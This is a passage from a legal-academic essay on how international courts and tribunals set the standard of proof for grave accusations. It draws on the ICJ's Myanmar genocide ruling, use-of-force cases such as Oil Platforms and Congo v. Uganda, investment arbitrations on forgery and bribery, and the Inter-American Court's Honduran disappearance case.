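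The meaning of "destroy" matters too, because the broader it is, the easier it is to be fully convinced that someone intended to destroy a group. The judges explained that destruction is not confined to the death or physical injury of a group's members, though they tied it to the acts the treaty lists. Serious mental harm, for example, may help to end a group's existence while its members survive. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, complain that the Court's approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If they are right, the Court has changed what a claimant must prove, not how sure the judges must be. A state worried about its reputation would have reason to object to either change. But Milanovic finds that much of the Court's discussion of the definition also repeats settled positions, so how much the definition has changed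 is open to dispute.

### The milder charges

The Court also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by civilians acting alongside its security forces, to punish genocide, and to enact the legislation the treaty requires. If the doubtful judges held back because they feared condemning a state, one might expect some of them to have accepted these milder charges.

There is little evidence for this. The Court rejected one of the lesser accusations, that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private people to commit genocide (Mail & Guardian, *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling*, 2026). Incitement is an Article III act, so it required the same "fully conclusive" proof as genocide itself. The Chinese judge voted for Myanmar on all but one count (Outlook India, *Myanmar Calls ICJ Genocide Ruling 'Unfair'*), so that judge mostly voted the same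 way even when most of the stigma was removed.

Wider agreement on a milder charge would not settle the matter, because the charges require the claimant to prove different things. Anyone can check whether a country has passed a law against genocide without working out what a general intended. The charge of failing to prevent genocide depends much more on the main charge, because the 2007 rule requires that genocide occurred. A judge who doubts that anyone meant to destroy the Rohingya must therefore reject the prevention charge too, however little stigma it carries.

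### Acting on a risk or a suspicion

A state must act on far less evidence than the Court needs to find that it committed genocide. As in the Court's 2007 judgment, the duty to prevent genocide applies as soon as the state knows, or ought to know, of a serious risk. The duty to investigate arises when there are reasonable grounds to suspect genocide or one of the related acts, and the investigation must be prompt, thorough, effective, independent and impartial. Myanmar had set up commissions and military inquiries and had prosecuted a few people, but the Court found this inadequate.

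These triggers determine when a state must act. They are easy to confuse with the standard of proof, which is how sure judges must be, years later, that a trigger was met and the state did not do enough.

| Charge | What the claimant must show | How sure the judges must be |
|---|---|---|
| Committing genocide | The state's forces carried out listed acts, intending to destroy the group | Fully convinced |
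| Failing to prevent it | The state knew or should have known of a serious risk and did not do what it could | Highly certain |
| Failing to investigate it | There were reasonable grounds for suspicion and no adequate investigation followed | Highly certain |

Suppose that a one-in-five chance of genocide counts as a serious risk, though the Court has fixed no number. A government with good intelligence of such a chance must act, even though genocide probably won't happen. To hold the government responsible later, a court must be highly certain that the government had that intelligence or should have had it. By the threshold formula, acting at one in five makes sense if a missed danger does at least four times as much harm as a needless precaution.

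Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, goes a little further and reads the judgment as recognising that a state may breach the duty to prevent genocide when there is a serious risk of it. If that means a state can now breach the duty even if no genocide follows, the judges have loosened the 2007 rule, and a court could find a failure to prevent genocide without first being fully convinced that anyone committed it.

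The low triggers for precautions fit the stigma rationale fairly well, because nobody condemns a government at the stage when it must take them. International law requires precautions against genocide on evidence far too weak to support a finding of genocide, even though they can be difficult for a government that has to restrain its own army or put pressure on an ally. The high standard applies only when a court later finds that the government broke its obligations.

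But the burden rationale can explain part of the same pattern. An investigation burdens a state less than what it may owe for genocide, so one would expect a lower threshold for an investigation even if reputation didn't matter. The duty to prevent depends on what the state can do, and the government largely chooses its own measures. An outside order to stop a particular programme would leave it much less choice. A mere risk can trigger a heavy duty, but an international body may still need stronger evidence to impose some other burdens.

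### What the finding did to Myanmar

The judgment concerns Myanmar's responsibility as a state and does not decide whether any commander is guilty of a crime, but the press described it in the language of criminal trials. Regan's report for CNN was headlined *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority*, and Eastern Eye's was headlined *Myanmar rejects genocide verdict after UN court ruling on Rohingya*. Many readers will have thought that the Court had convicted Myanmar.

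Myanmar's government reacted much as a convicted defendant might. The president's spokeswoman said the next day that the country had been "unjustly accused". She complained that only nine of the fifteen judges had agreed, according to Africanews' *Myanmar rejects ICJ Rohingya genocide ruling as 'unfair'* (2026), but she did not argue about the facts.

This objection is legally weak because the Court decides by majority, but it does point to a real difference between the Court and a criminal trial. Some national systems require a unanimous jury to convict, so one doubtful juror can prevent a conviction. At the International Court of Justice, each judge must be fully convinced before voting to find genocide, but the Court can make that finding while six judges remain unconvinced. If the high standard exists to protect states from mistaken condemnation, it is odd to apply it to each judge separately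 and then let a nine-to-six majority decide.

Myanmar already bore some of the stigma before the judgment, because the United States and Canada had declared the atrocities a genocide without having to meet any court's standard of proof. The Court's finding probably carries more authority, partly because its standard was so high, but the harm from a mistaken finding would have been only the additional damage to Myanmar's reputation.

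For survivors, the condemnation was valuable in itself. Murshid Alam, who was twelve when he was driven from his home, told CNN that it was the difference between a tragedy and "a crime that must be answered for". Mohammed Osman, who lost his parents and four siblings, watched the proceedings from a refugee camp in Bangladesh. "We were not lying about the genocide," he said afterwards. Their reactions suggest that the threshold formula is incomplete, because it counts stigma only as a harm caused by mistaken findings. When the accusation is true, a court that declines to make the finding denies victims a condemnation they are owed, which strengthens Gaja's objection to the high standard.

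The finding may also harm more than Myanmar's reputation. Antonia Mulvey, who directs the human rights group Legal Action Worldwide, told WGCU that all countries should review their trade and financial ties with Myanmar, including supplies of arms and jet fuel. Eastern Eye suggested that the ruling could complicate diplomacy for Min Aung Hlaing, Myanmar's leader, who commanded the military during the crackdown. If other governments act on such advice, stigma will have led to losses of money and security, and the *S* and *B* of the formula will be hard to tell apart. The burden of a finding could then be much larger than anything the judges order.

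The Court ordered Myanmar to let the refugees return safely and voluntarily, investigate and punish those responsible, and pay compensation for harm that restitution cannot repair. Myanmar has two years to report on its measures, and the Court will address the amount of compensation later. But the Court cannot enforce these orders. If Myanmar doesn't comply, the matter would go to the Security Council, where China, one of Myanmar's few lasting partners, has a veto. Myanmar may never pay or take anyone back, but it would still be the first state that the Court has held responsible for committing genocide.

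## Unlawful force and aggression: Nicaragua, Iran, Uganda and Eritrea

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, and Article 51 lets a state defend itself against an "armed attack". The gravest breaches of the ban are usually called aggression. Aggression was a standard example of an "international crime" when the International Law Commission still thought that states could commit crimes. If courts raise the standard of proof because of stigma, they should raise it for aggression nearly as much as for genocide.

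A court can call the same invasion unlawful force or aggression, and aggression is the far more shaming label. The effect of stigma is harder to isolate in genocide cases, because the more shaming charge also requires proof of intent to destroy a group.

### Nicaragua v. United States

The International Court of Justice gave its three main judgments on the use of force before 2007, when it began to require "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide. Bills groups the three under the heading of "conclusive" evidence, but she calls the standard "clear and convincing" in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), "conclusive" in *Oil Platforms* (2003) and "convincing" in *Congo v. Uganda* (2005).

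Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. The United States argued that it was protecting other states from Nicaragua, but the Court rejected this defence. *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003) observes that the judges did not try to formulate a standard of proof and only said at times that the evidence on some point was "insufficient". So "clear and convincing" is a scholar's inference about what they required.

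The case is also unusual because the United States refused to take part once the Court turned to the merits. Farnelli argues that the standard normally depends on the gravity of the allegation and on whether the other side has produced evidence against it, and that the Court works differently when one party does not take part. If he is right, the American absence may explain the Court's wording just as well as the charge does.

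### Oil Platforms: suggestive but not conclusive

During their war in the 1980s, Iran and Iraq attacked ships in the Persian Gulf. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran. Three days later the American navy almost completely destroyed one Iranian oil platform and severely damaged another. In April 1988, after a mine struck the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts*, the navy attacked two more oil complexes. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty that guaranteed freedom of commerce between the two countries.

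Although Iran was the claimant, the International Court of Justice (2003) required the United States to prove that it had acted in self-defence. The United States had to show that Iran had attacked it, that the attacks were grave enough to count as armed attacks, that its response was necessary and proportionate, and that the platforms were legitimate military targets.

The United States failed at the first step, which was to prove that Iran had fired the missile that hit the tanker. It had recovered no fragments of that missile, and the judges found its satellite pictures of alleged Iranian launch sites too unclear. A Kuwaiti officer testified that he had seen the missile pass overhead from the direction of those sites, but he made his statement ten years later, and the Arabic version left out the missile's bearing. Fragments of other missiles fired at Kuwait earlier that year pointed to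 a type that Iran could have launched from there. The judges called that evidence "suggestive, but no more". Shipping and defence publications had also blamed Iran, but nobody could tell the judges where they got their information, and many reports may come from one source.

Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile to draw other countries into the war. The judges said they did not have to decide between Iran and Iraq "on the basis of a balance of evidence". If the evidence did not establish that Iran was responsible, the United States had failed to prove its case. Under the ordinary civil standard, they would have asked whether Iran was more likely than not to have fired the missile. With only two serious suspects, that is nearly the same as asking which was more likely to have done it. The judges may have wanted stronger proof than that, or thought the evidence too limited to support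 any estimate.

The evidence about the mine was much stronger. Other mines moored in the same area had serial numbers that matched known Iranian mines, including some that the Americans had found on an Iranian vessel. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Highly suggestive evidence usually makes a claim more likely than not, so here they do seem to have required heightened proof.

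Higgins complained that nobody could check her colleagues' conclusions about the evidence, because the Court had named the party with the burden of proof but not the standard that party had to meet. She did not say the conclusions were wrong. The judges devoted fifteen paragraphs to the conflicting evidence about the missile and one to the mines, where the evidence was consistent. They also said they were "not sufficiently convinced" that Iran had used the platforms for military purposes, without separating first-hand reports from repetitions. She found only one principle in the earlier cases, a general agreement that graver charges require more confidence in the evidence, and she accepted it without giving a reason.

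Stigma does not easily justify heightened proof in this case. A finding that Iran had attacked American ships would have damaged Iran's standing, but rejecting the American defence implied that the United States had bombed another country's oil platforms without justification, which also damages a state's standing. If the two harms are equally bad, stigma is no reason to go above the ordinary standard. A better justification is that nobody can undo a military attack, so a state that chooses to strike first and prove its reasons later should bear the risk that its proof falls short. That reason is closer to the burden rationale than to the stigma rationale, though the state it protects from loss is the target of the strike.

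The American defence would probably have failed under a lower standard too, because the judges said the incidents before the first American attack would not have amounted to an armed attack even if Iran had been behind all of them. For example, the missile was fired from more than 100 kilometres away, too far to aim at a particular ship. Iran's own claim also failed, because the judges found no breach of the treaty's guarantee of free commerce.

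### Congo v. Uganda: the missing word

Judge Bruno Simma agreed with the Court's position on the American attacks in *Oil Platforms*, but in *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma* (2003) he criticised the Court's "inappropriate self-restraint" in stating that position. Two years later he made a similar criticism in a case involving a much larger use of force.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 over what it called "acts of armed aggression", according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005). The Court held that Uganda had violated the ban on the use of force. It treated the violation as grave because the intervention was so large and lasted so long, but it did not call the intervention aggression.

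*Separate opinion of Judge Simma* calls this a "deliberate omission" that would strike any politically alert reader. Uganda had invaded an area the size of Germany, controlled it for several years alongside friendly Congolese warlords, and taken its natural resources. Simma agreed with the criticism by Judge Nabil Elaraby, who had voted for the judgment. *Separate Opinion of Judge Elaraby* (2005) argues that aggression was central to Congo's case and that the Court had authority to rule on it. It describes the facts the Court had already accepted as a "clear instance of aggression".

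Withholding a label could in principle partly replace a higher standard of proof. In the first worked example of the threshold formula, the threshold was 0.90 with stigma and 0.75 without it. Suppose the word "aggression" carries all the stigma. A court that was 80 per cent sure of the facts could then find unlawful force and order compensation, but should not use the word. The improbability rationale could not justify this difference, because both descriptions rest on the same, equally probable facts.

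That does not seem to be what happened in Uganda's case. Elaraby argued that Congo had nothing left to prove. The majority may have wanted to leave the word "aggression" to the United Nations Security Council, which has its own power under the Charter to determine that a state has committed it. Whatever the motive, the omission is poor evidence that the judges wanted stronger proof before using a more shaming word.

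Withholding the label and raising the standard of proof also protect different states. A higher standard mostly helps states against which the evidence is weak, and these are more likely to be innocent. Withholding the label spares every losing state, even a clear aggressor, and denies the victim a condemnation it may have wanted. But the victim can still get compensation in a case it might have lost under a stricter standard. Nuclear inspectors, who also avoid certain labels, face a similar choice.

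The Court did not call Uganda's use of force aggression. It still ordered Uganda in 2022 to pay Congo $325 million, in five yearly instalments of $65 million ending in September 2026, according to Ventura, in *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*. Careful wording can reduce the stigma of a finding, but not the burden on the state. If a state mainly worries about the burden of a mistaken finding, only stronger proof or a lighter order will help.

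### Why the Claims Commission stopped short of criminal proof

In her 2003 opinion, Higgins cited the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission as a tribunal that had paid proper attention to the standard of proof. Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a war from May 1998 to December 2000, and their peace agreement set up the commission, a panel of five arbitrators, to decide claims for the damage. Gaja later relied on the commission when he criticized the genocide cases.

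The Commission addressed the standard of proof in two awards of July 2003, one for each country's claims about the treatment of prisoners of war. Each country was both accuser and accused, as in Croatia's case against Serbia. The Commission's rules did not specify a standard. Ethiopia's lawyer wanted evidence that was "very compelling, very credible, very convincing", and Eritrea's wanted "clear and convincing" evidence. Both sides mentioned the seriousness of the alleged violations and cited the International Court of Justice on grave charges against states.

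The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission required clear and convincing evidence, "particularly in light of the gravity of some of the claims". It rejected any suggestion that claims involving potentially criminal conduct by individuals called for the higher standard of proof used in criminal trials. It explained that it was not a criminal tribunal and had to decide whether states had breached international law under the normal principles of state responsibility. The Commission repeated these reasons word for word in the award on Ethiopia's claims.

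Four years later, in Bosnia's case, the International Court of Justice started from the same premise and reached nearly the opposite result. The Commission's position is easier to defend, because it at least gave a reason for not raising the standard further. But it supports Gaja's argument less than he suggests, since the Commission did raise the standard because of gravity, though only by one step.

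They did not explain why gravity justified even that step. They also wrote that very serious matters do not "fundamentally transform the quantum of evidence required", which is hard to reconcile with raising the standard because of gravity at all. Perhaps they thought condemning a state justified some extra caution, but much less than sending a person to prison. Or they may simply have accepted a standard both governments had asked for.

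The arbitrators announced one standard for all their findings, whether the claim was about murder or stolen watches. If stigma had been their main concern, they could have reserved the higher standard for claims of shameful conduct and used the ordinary one for the rest. A single standard was simpler to apply, and they had many allegations to decide in a limited time.

The arbitrators may have applied the standard less uniformly in practice. Eritrea submitted declarations from 48 former prisoners. Three described Ethiopian soldiers shooting the prisoners' wounded comrades. The arbitrators did not think this was enough to show frequent or recurring killing. Many more described beatings, and the arbitrators found this evidence "clear, convincing and essentially unrebutted". They also held Ethiopia liable for making prisoners march barefoot. They seem to have applied something closer to the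 ordinary civil standard to the theft of prisoners' belongings, where they found Ethiopia liable after "weighing the conflicting evidence", which they admitted they could not fully reconcile.

The arbitrators had decided to rule mainly on violations that were frequent or pervasive, and three accounts of killing show less of a pattern than dozens of accounts of beatings. As in the Corfu Channel case, the amount of evidence can explain the different outcomes even if the standard of proof was the same. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the arbitrators required stronger proof of killing because it was more shameful.

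### The attack on Badme

On 19 December 2005, the day of the judgment against Uganda, the Commission ruled on who had broken the ban on force. Ethiopia claimed that Eritrea had launched a planned, full-scale invasion at many points along the border in May and June 1998. Eritrea replied that Ethiopia had been occupying Eritrean land around the town of Badme, that Ethiopian militia had killed eight Eritrean soldiers on 6 and 7 May, and that Ethiopia had declared war on 13 May. On the last day of the hearing, Eritrea added that it had acted in self-defence.

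The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award, Jus Ad Bellum* (2005) rejected these defences, mostly on points of law. A good claim to disputed land does not entitle a state to take it by force, and clashes between small patrols are not an armed attack, even if soldiers die. The arbitrators therefore did not have to decide whose account of the clashes was true. The Ethiopian resolution of 13 May only condemned the invasion and demanded that Eritrea withdraw, so it was not a declaration of war.

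At about 5:30 on the morning of 12 May, at least two Eritrean brigades with tanks and artillery attacked Badme and other places nearby. The "weight of the evidence" indicated that only militia and some police defended them. The arbitrators held that Eritrea had violated Article 2(4) by attacking and occupying Badme, "then under peaceful administration by Ethiopia", and other nearby territory, and that it owed compensation.

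Ethiopia's larger accusation, that Eritrea had planned an invasion along the whole border, failed for lack of proof. The arbitrators could not tell whether Eritrea had planned its later attacks further east in advance or had launched them in response to the fighting. Such an invasion is a more shameful charge than the seizure of one disputed area, but it is also harder to prove because it requires evidence of what the commanders intended. The standard of proof mattered little to the charge that succeeded, because Eritrea did not deny taking Badme and argued mainly that it had been entitled to do so.

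The award does not restate the standard of proof. The American Society of International Law's note on the later damages awards, *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission*, describes "clear and convincing proof" as the requirement for liability generally, so it probably applied here too. The award also does not contain the word "aggression". But Ethiopia had framed its claim as a use of force contrary to the Charter, so the arbitrators, unlike the judges in Uganda's case, were not avoiding a word central to the claim.

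The arbitrators also said that they were not deciding the origins of the war. The peace agreement had left that question to a separate body, which the Secretary-General of the Organization of African Unity was to appoint but which never came into being. The legal blog Opinio Juris nevertheless covered the award within days under the title *Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission Finds Eritrean Liability for Start of Conflict* (2005). The Commission's careful wording did not protect Eritrea from that headline, and there was no other official ruling on who had started the war.

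## Fraud, forgery and corruption in arbitration

In all the cases discussed so far, one state accused another. When a private company takes a state to arbitration, either side may accuse the other of fraud, forgery or bribery. If arbitrators want stronger proof only when the accused is a state, they are protecting something only states have, such as their standing with other governments. If they want it for private parties too, the reason must be more general.

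A company cannot sue a state at the International Court of Justice, but many states have signed treaties that protect foreign investors and let them take disputes to arbitration. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, for example, most member states consent to arbitration in advance. An investor from another member state can give its own consent by filing a claim after three months without a settlement. Many such claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body, where a panel of three arbitrators usually decides them. Once both sides have consented in writing, neither can withdraw its consent on its own.

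### Dadras v. Iran

Iran and the United States set up a tribunal in 1981 as part of the settlement that freed the American hostages in Tehran. It heard claims by Americans against the Iranian state and companies it controlled. One claimant, the Iranian-born American architect Aly Dadras, had adapted the plans for about 5,000 homes in Tehran to a system of prefabricated concrete parts. The Tehran Redevelopment Corporation never paid him for this work, and he relied on a contract dated 9 September 1978 in which it promised him $3,109,436.

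Iran and the corporation answered that the contract was a forgery. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1995) required "clear and convincing evidence" of this, and said that forgery needed a higher degree of probability than the other allegations in the case. The arbitrators said forgery is a particularly grave accusation because it implies fraud and an intent to deceive. They found support in American and English law, and in one of the tribunal's earlier awards, on bribery. They considered the exact name of the standard less important than the fact that it was higher than usual.

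The corporation also had defences that accused nobody of dishonesty. It argued that a second director should have signed, that the company seal was missing, and that the drawings were incomplete and inadequate. Any of these might have cost Dadras much or all of the same fee, yet the arbitrators raised the standard of proof only for forgery. Because the possible loss was about the same and the accusation was different, the case is unusually good evidence that stigma alone can raise the standard. The arbitrators gave the gravity of the accusation as their reason. Forged contracts are presumably also rarer than inadequate drawings, which would be a reason to want more evidence of forgery but would not require a higher standard.

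The two standards are awkward to apply together. Dadras had to prove, on the ordinary standard, that the corporation had agreed to the contract, while Iran had to prove, on a higher standard, that the contract was forged. Suppose the arbitrators had thought forgery 60 per cent likely. Iran would have failed to prove forgery, but Dadras would also have failed to prove that he had a contract. If the arbitrators had then treated the contract as valid because Iran had not proved forgery, they would have awarded him millions of dollars on a document they thought was probably forged.

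They found that Iran had not proved forgery "even by a preponderance of the evidence", so they did not face this problem. Iran had first denied that any negotiations took place, then produced a letter in which Dadras described them. Iran's own expert testified that one of the signatures Iran had challenged was genuine. Iran attributed Dadras's drawings to another firm of architects, but the drawings bore the name of a company he had founded.

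Iran's best point was that the letter, dated 11 September, two days after the supposed signing, mentioned a draft contract but no signed one. Dadras said he had written it on 21 August and misdated it. The arbitrators believed him, partly because he was writing in Persian after almost thirty years in the United States and converting dates between three calendars. The Iranian arbitrator dissented.

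The majority awarded Dadras his fee with interest. They also ordered Iran and the corporation to pay him $75,000 in costs, more than usual, because pursuing unfounded forgery allegations had disrupted the case. Penalising reckless accusations gives some protection to an innocent person's reputation and, unlike a higher standard of proof, does not make true accusations harder to prove.

### EDF v. Romania

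In ICSID's *EDF Services Limited v. Republic of Romania* (2009), the accused was a state. EDF, a Jersey company, had invested in duty-free shops in Romania. It claimed more than $130 million, according to Whitsitt's *ICSID Tribunal Confirms that Allegations of Corruption Must Be Substantiated* (2009). Among other things, it accused Romanian officials of asking for a bribe.

Investors accuse states of corruption less often than states accuse investors of bribing their officials. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Corruption as a sword in investor state arbitrations* (2018) explains that an investor can usually base a claim on a request for a bribe only if it did not pay, since an investor who paid does not have clean hands either.

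The arbitrators in the Romanian case required clear and convincing evidence because the accusation was serious and involved "officials at the highest level". EDF relied on the testimony of its own people, and Romania's witnesses denied that anyone had asked for a bribe. The arbitrators found that the evidence did not meet that standard and dismissed all of EDF's claims.

Their remark about high officials suggests that the rank of the accused mattered, but it is less clear that being a state did. Dadras was a private person, and the arbitrators gave him the same protection against an accusation made by a state. In *Siag v. Egypt*, also decided in 2009, Egypt objected to a claim on the ground that an investor had committed fraud, and the arbitrators again required clear and convincing evidence. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes a commercial case in which Bariven, a subsidiary of Venezuela's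 state oil company, refused to pay a supplier and alleged corruption. The arbitrators required clear and convincing evidence in almost the same words as in the Romanian case.

These cases therefore support a broader stigma rationale than the one about states. Arbitrators seem to have thought that nobody, whether an architect, a supplier or a government, should be branded dishonest on ordinary proof. An individual may need the protection more than a state does, because a finding of forgery could end an architect's career, while a finding of bribery would not have threatened Romania's statehood. When the accused is a state, the arbitrators may also be protecting individual officials, who are not parties to the case and cannot defend themselves in it.

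### Libananco v. Turkey

Two years later, another ICSID tribunal doubted that the standard of proof should rise. In June 2003 Turkish soldiers and police seized the premises of two electricity companies, ÇEAŞ and Kepez, and the government cancelled concessions that would have run until 2058. The Uzan family controlled both companies, and Cem Uzan led a political party that was challenging the government. Libananco, a Cypriot company that an associate of the family had acquired in 2002, claimed it had owned most of the shares before the seizure.

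Turkey accused Libananco of relying on fraudulent documents. It also argued that the company was the family under another name, and so not a foreign investor with a right to arbitrate. Libananco said the second argument amounted to an accusation of fraud and so should need stronger proof. It quoted Judge Higgins's remark that graver charges require more confidence in the evidence. Turkey replied that continental European legal systems have no special standard for fraud, and that in England the civil standard does not change with the seriousness of the allegation.

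The arbitrators accepted that fraud is a serious allegation, but did not think this "(without more)" required a heightened standard. They agreed with Higgins, but took her remark to mean that a tribunal may need more persuasive evidence of something inherently improbable, which is the improbability rationale. On this view, an allegation of fraud could be extremely shaming and still need only ordinary proof, as long as the circumstances made it plausible.

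The Libananco arbitrators' view on the standard of proof for fraud is weaker authority than it looks, because it did not decide the case. Libananco lost because it failed to prove that it had owned the shares before the seizure, which both sides agreed it had to do. The arbitrators themselves said that the standard for fraud was "of academic interest only".

Other arbitrators had not settled the matter either, at least as of 2023. The panel in the Romanian case thought there was a general consensus in favour of a high standard for corruption, but Khvalei, in *Standards of Proof for Allegations of Corruption in International Arbitration*, finds that most tribunals have used the ordinary standard. Jus Mundi's *Standard of proof* (2023) reports "no uniformity in arbitral practice" on fraud, corruption and other illegality. The disagreement can persist because arbitrators do not have to follow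 each other's awards and no higher court reviews them all.

### Proving what people hide

People who pay bribes or forge contracts try not to leave evidence. The magazine Thirdly, which is for arbitration practitioners, criticises the award in the Romanian case on this ground. The arbitrators recognised how hard it was for EDF to prove corruption even on the balance of probabilities, but still required a higher standard of proof. Bariven submitted documents from an American criminal case linking its supplier to a Venezuelan businessman's bribery scheme, but the arbitrators in its case wanted proof of corruption in the particular purchase contract. Heightened proof like this may most help those who are best at hiding what they did.

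One reply is that arbitrators can infer a bribe from the circumstances without lowering the standard. They did so in *Metal-Tech v. Uzbekistan* (2013). Metal-Tech, an Israeli manufacturer, had invested in a molybdenum business in Uzbekistan and brought a claim under the Israel-Uzbekistan investment treaty. Uzbekistan answered that the company had obtained its investment by corruption. Kluwer Arbitration Blog reports that Metal-Tech had paid about $4 million to several people it called consultants, including an Uzbek official and the then prime minister's brother.

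The arbitrators did not need a confession to conclude that these payments were bribes. Sierra Club Canada's *Investor corruption, bilateral investment treaties and international arbitration* lists the warning signs: the consultants lacked relevant qualifications, their fees came to about a fifth of the project's value, their services were vague, and some of the money went to accounts in Switzerland and the British Virgin Islands. Metal-Tech gave no convincing innocent explanation. The arbitrators held that they had no jurisdiction over its claims or Uzbekistan's counterclaims. Wolters Kluwer's *Proving Corruption in Arbitration* describes this as one of the few cases in which an allegation of corruption decisively influenced the outcome. In most others, the arbitrators discussed the allegation and found it unproven.

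A company's failure to produce records of its consultants' work can be strong evidence of bribery. Suppose nine in ten honest companies could produce such records, and only two in ten corrupt ones could. If the probability of bribery was 50 per cent beforehand, a failure to produce the records raises it to about 89 per cent. If the company also paid the consultants offshore, and corrupt companies are three times as likely as honest ones to do that, the probability rises to 96 per cent, assuming the two signs are independent. That would satisfy most ideas of clear and convincing evidence, even without direct evidence of a bribe.

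Other tribunals have reasoned similarly. In *Europe Cement v. Turkey*, which concerned the same two electricity companies as Libananco's claim, the arbitrators drew a "strong inference" that the claimant had never bought its shares. In the passage quoted by Kluwer Arbitration Blog, they add that this implied the claimant's documents were not authentic. Aceris Law describes a corruption case against Laos in which the arbitrators looked for clear and convincing evidence, but not of "every element of every allegation".

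The reply works less well for the accusation against Romania. A company that really hired consultants should have evidence of their work, but an official who never asked for a bribe has no paperwork to prove it. He can only deny the accusation, as a guilty official also could. When it is one person's word against another's, the tribunal may have little to draw inferences from, and a higher standard of proof will then let some guilty officials escape.

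That alone does not show that the standard is too high. A private conversation is easy to hide but also easy to invent, and an investor claiming $130 million has a motive to invent one. Concealment lowers the threshold in the formula only if it makes a missed finding more harmful, for example because others learn that hiding evidence works. The same condition would apply to a government suspected of hiding AI training.

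The Uzbek case also complicates the idea that heightened proof protects states from stigma. Uzbekistan alleged that people close to its own government had taken bribes. The finding embarrassed the state but spared it from defending Metal-Tech's claims on the merits. A higher standard would have protected its reputation more but made its defence harder to prove. The government evidently thought the embarrassment worth bearing, although it is easier to accuse people close to a former prime minister than people close to one still in office.

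### The presumption of good faith

A separate principle, that international law does not presume bad faith, can seem to support requiring stronger proof against states. In the *Lac Lanoux* arbitration of 1957, Spain objected to a French plan to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees that fed a river flowing into Spain. France promised to return the same amount of water before the river reached Spain, but Spain worried that France would gain the power to cut off the supply. Because of this principle, the arbitrators would not assume that France would break its promise.

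Private parties can also invoke the presumption. Libananco argued on its own behalf that "good faith is to be presumed". It also quoted a 1926 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, under which whoever alleges a misuse of rights must prove it.

As that judgment suggests, the presumption concerns the burden of proof, not the standard. Iran already had to prove that Dadras's contract was a forgery, and EDF that Romanian officials had asked for a bribe, because they made the allegations. Presuming good faith adds nothing to that burden unless it also means that bad faith is rare, which is the improbability rationale again. The lake dispute also concerned what France might do in future, when it had not yet done anything wrong. It is reasonable to trust a government's promise when there is no evidence against it, but that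 does not justify demanding near-certainty once there is evidence that its officials have asked for a bribe.

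## Disappearances, torture and racism before human rights courts

Human rights courts hear accusations of torture, murder and racism, which can shame a government at least as much as a charge of bribery. The state often has much less money at stake than in investment arbitration, because many cases concern the treatment of one or two people. If courts require stronger proof because of stigma, they should require it here too, even when the compensation is small.

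### A disappearance in Honduras

On 12 September 1981 armed men in civilian clothes, driving a white Ford without number plates, kidnapped Manfredo Velásquez, a university student, from a car park in Tegucigalpa, Honduras. He never reappeared, and the government reported rumours that he had joined guerrillas in El Salvador. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which examines complaints against states in the Americas, took the case to court in 1986. In January 1988 gunmen killed a policeman whom the court had summoned to testify. Nine days later someone assassinated Miguel Angel Pavón, who had already testified.

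The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had no written rule on the standard of proof when it decided *Case of Velásquez-Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988). The judges wrote that they could not ignore "the special seriousness of finding" that a state had carried out or tolerated a practice of disappearances. They therefore wanted a standard that reflected the seriousness of the charge and could establish the truth "in a convincing manner". But they said that states do not appear before the court as criminal defendants. They also accepted circumstantial evidence, because Honduras controlled the means of finding out what happened on its territory.

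A court can consistently stress how serious a charge is and also make it easier to prove, because the seriousness affects how sure the judges must be, while the state's control of the facts affects what kinds of evidence they can rely on. Kidnappers who hide their prisoners leave few witnesses and no documents, so a court that insisted on direct evidence could almost never find that a disappearance had occurred, whatever its standard of proof. Arbitrators have reasoned similarly about bribes, and the International Court of Justice has done so about Myanmar's refusal to cooperate.

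Because the case was not criminal, Honduras also lacked some of a criminal defendant's protections. The judges could treat its silence or evasive answers as an admission. Honduras could not win just by pointing out that the Commission lacked evidence that only Honduras could supply. The Commission also did not have to name the kidnappers, prove their motive or show that anyone senior had ordered the crime.

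The Commission proved its case by first showing that between 100 and 150 people had disappeared in Honduras from 1981 to 1984, in much the same way. The authorities had usually watched the victims beforehand, the kidnappers' cars had tinted windows that required official permission, and officials denied holding prisoners who later turned up in their custody. The Commission then connected Velásquez to this practice. He was involved in activities that the authorities considered dangerous, armed men took him in daylight, and officials issued the usual denials. A former prisoner also testified that he had heard a man in the next room give his name as Manfredo Velásquez and ask for help. The government challenged this testimony because of the witness's criminal record, but the judges said that such a record does not disqualify a witness.

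A court can use this method and still require strong proof. If it is 95 per cent sure that the practice existed, and 95 per cent sure that the practice, if it existed, explains this kidnapping, it can be about 90 per cent sure of both. The method also largely overcomes the improbability rationale. It may be improbable that a government would secretly kidnap a student, but it is much less improbable if the government has already secretly kidnapped a hundred other people.

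Stigma fits the Honduran judgment better than the other reasons for heightened proof. The judges referred to the seriousness of *finding* that a state had done such things, whereas the International Court of Justice has usually referred to the gravity of the charge. The direct burden on Honduras was also fairly small, since the Commission sought a remedy and compensation in one man's case. But the judges did not explain why the finding was so serious, and the case did little to test how high their standard was, because Honduras submitted no documents on the merits and relied mainly on three officers who denied any involvement. The judges added that Honduras would have been responsible even without proof that its agents took Velásquez, because it had clearly failed to investigate.

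### Ireland v. United Kingdom: a special stigma

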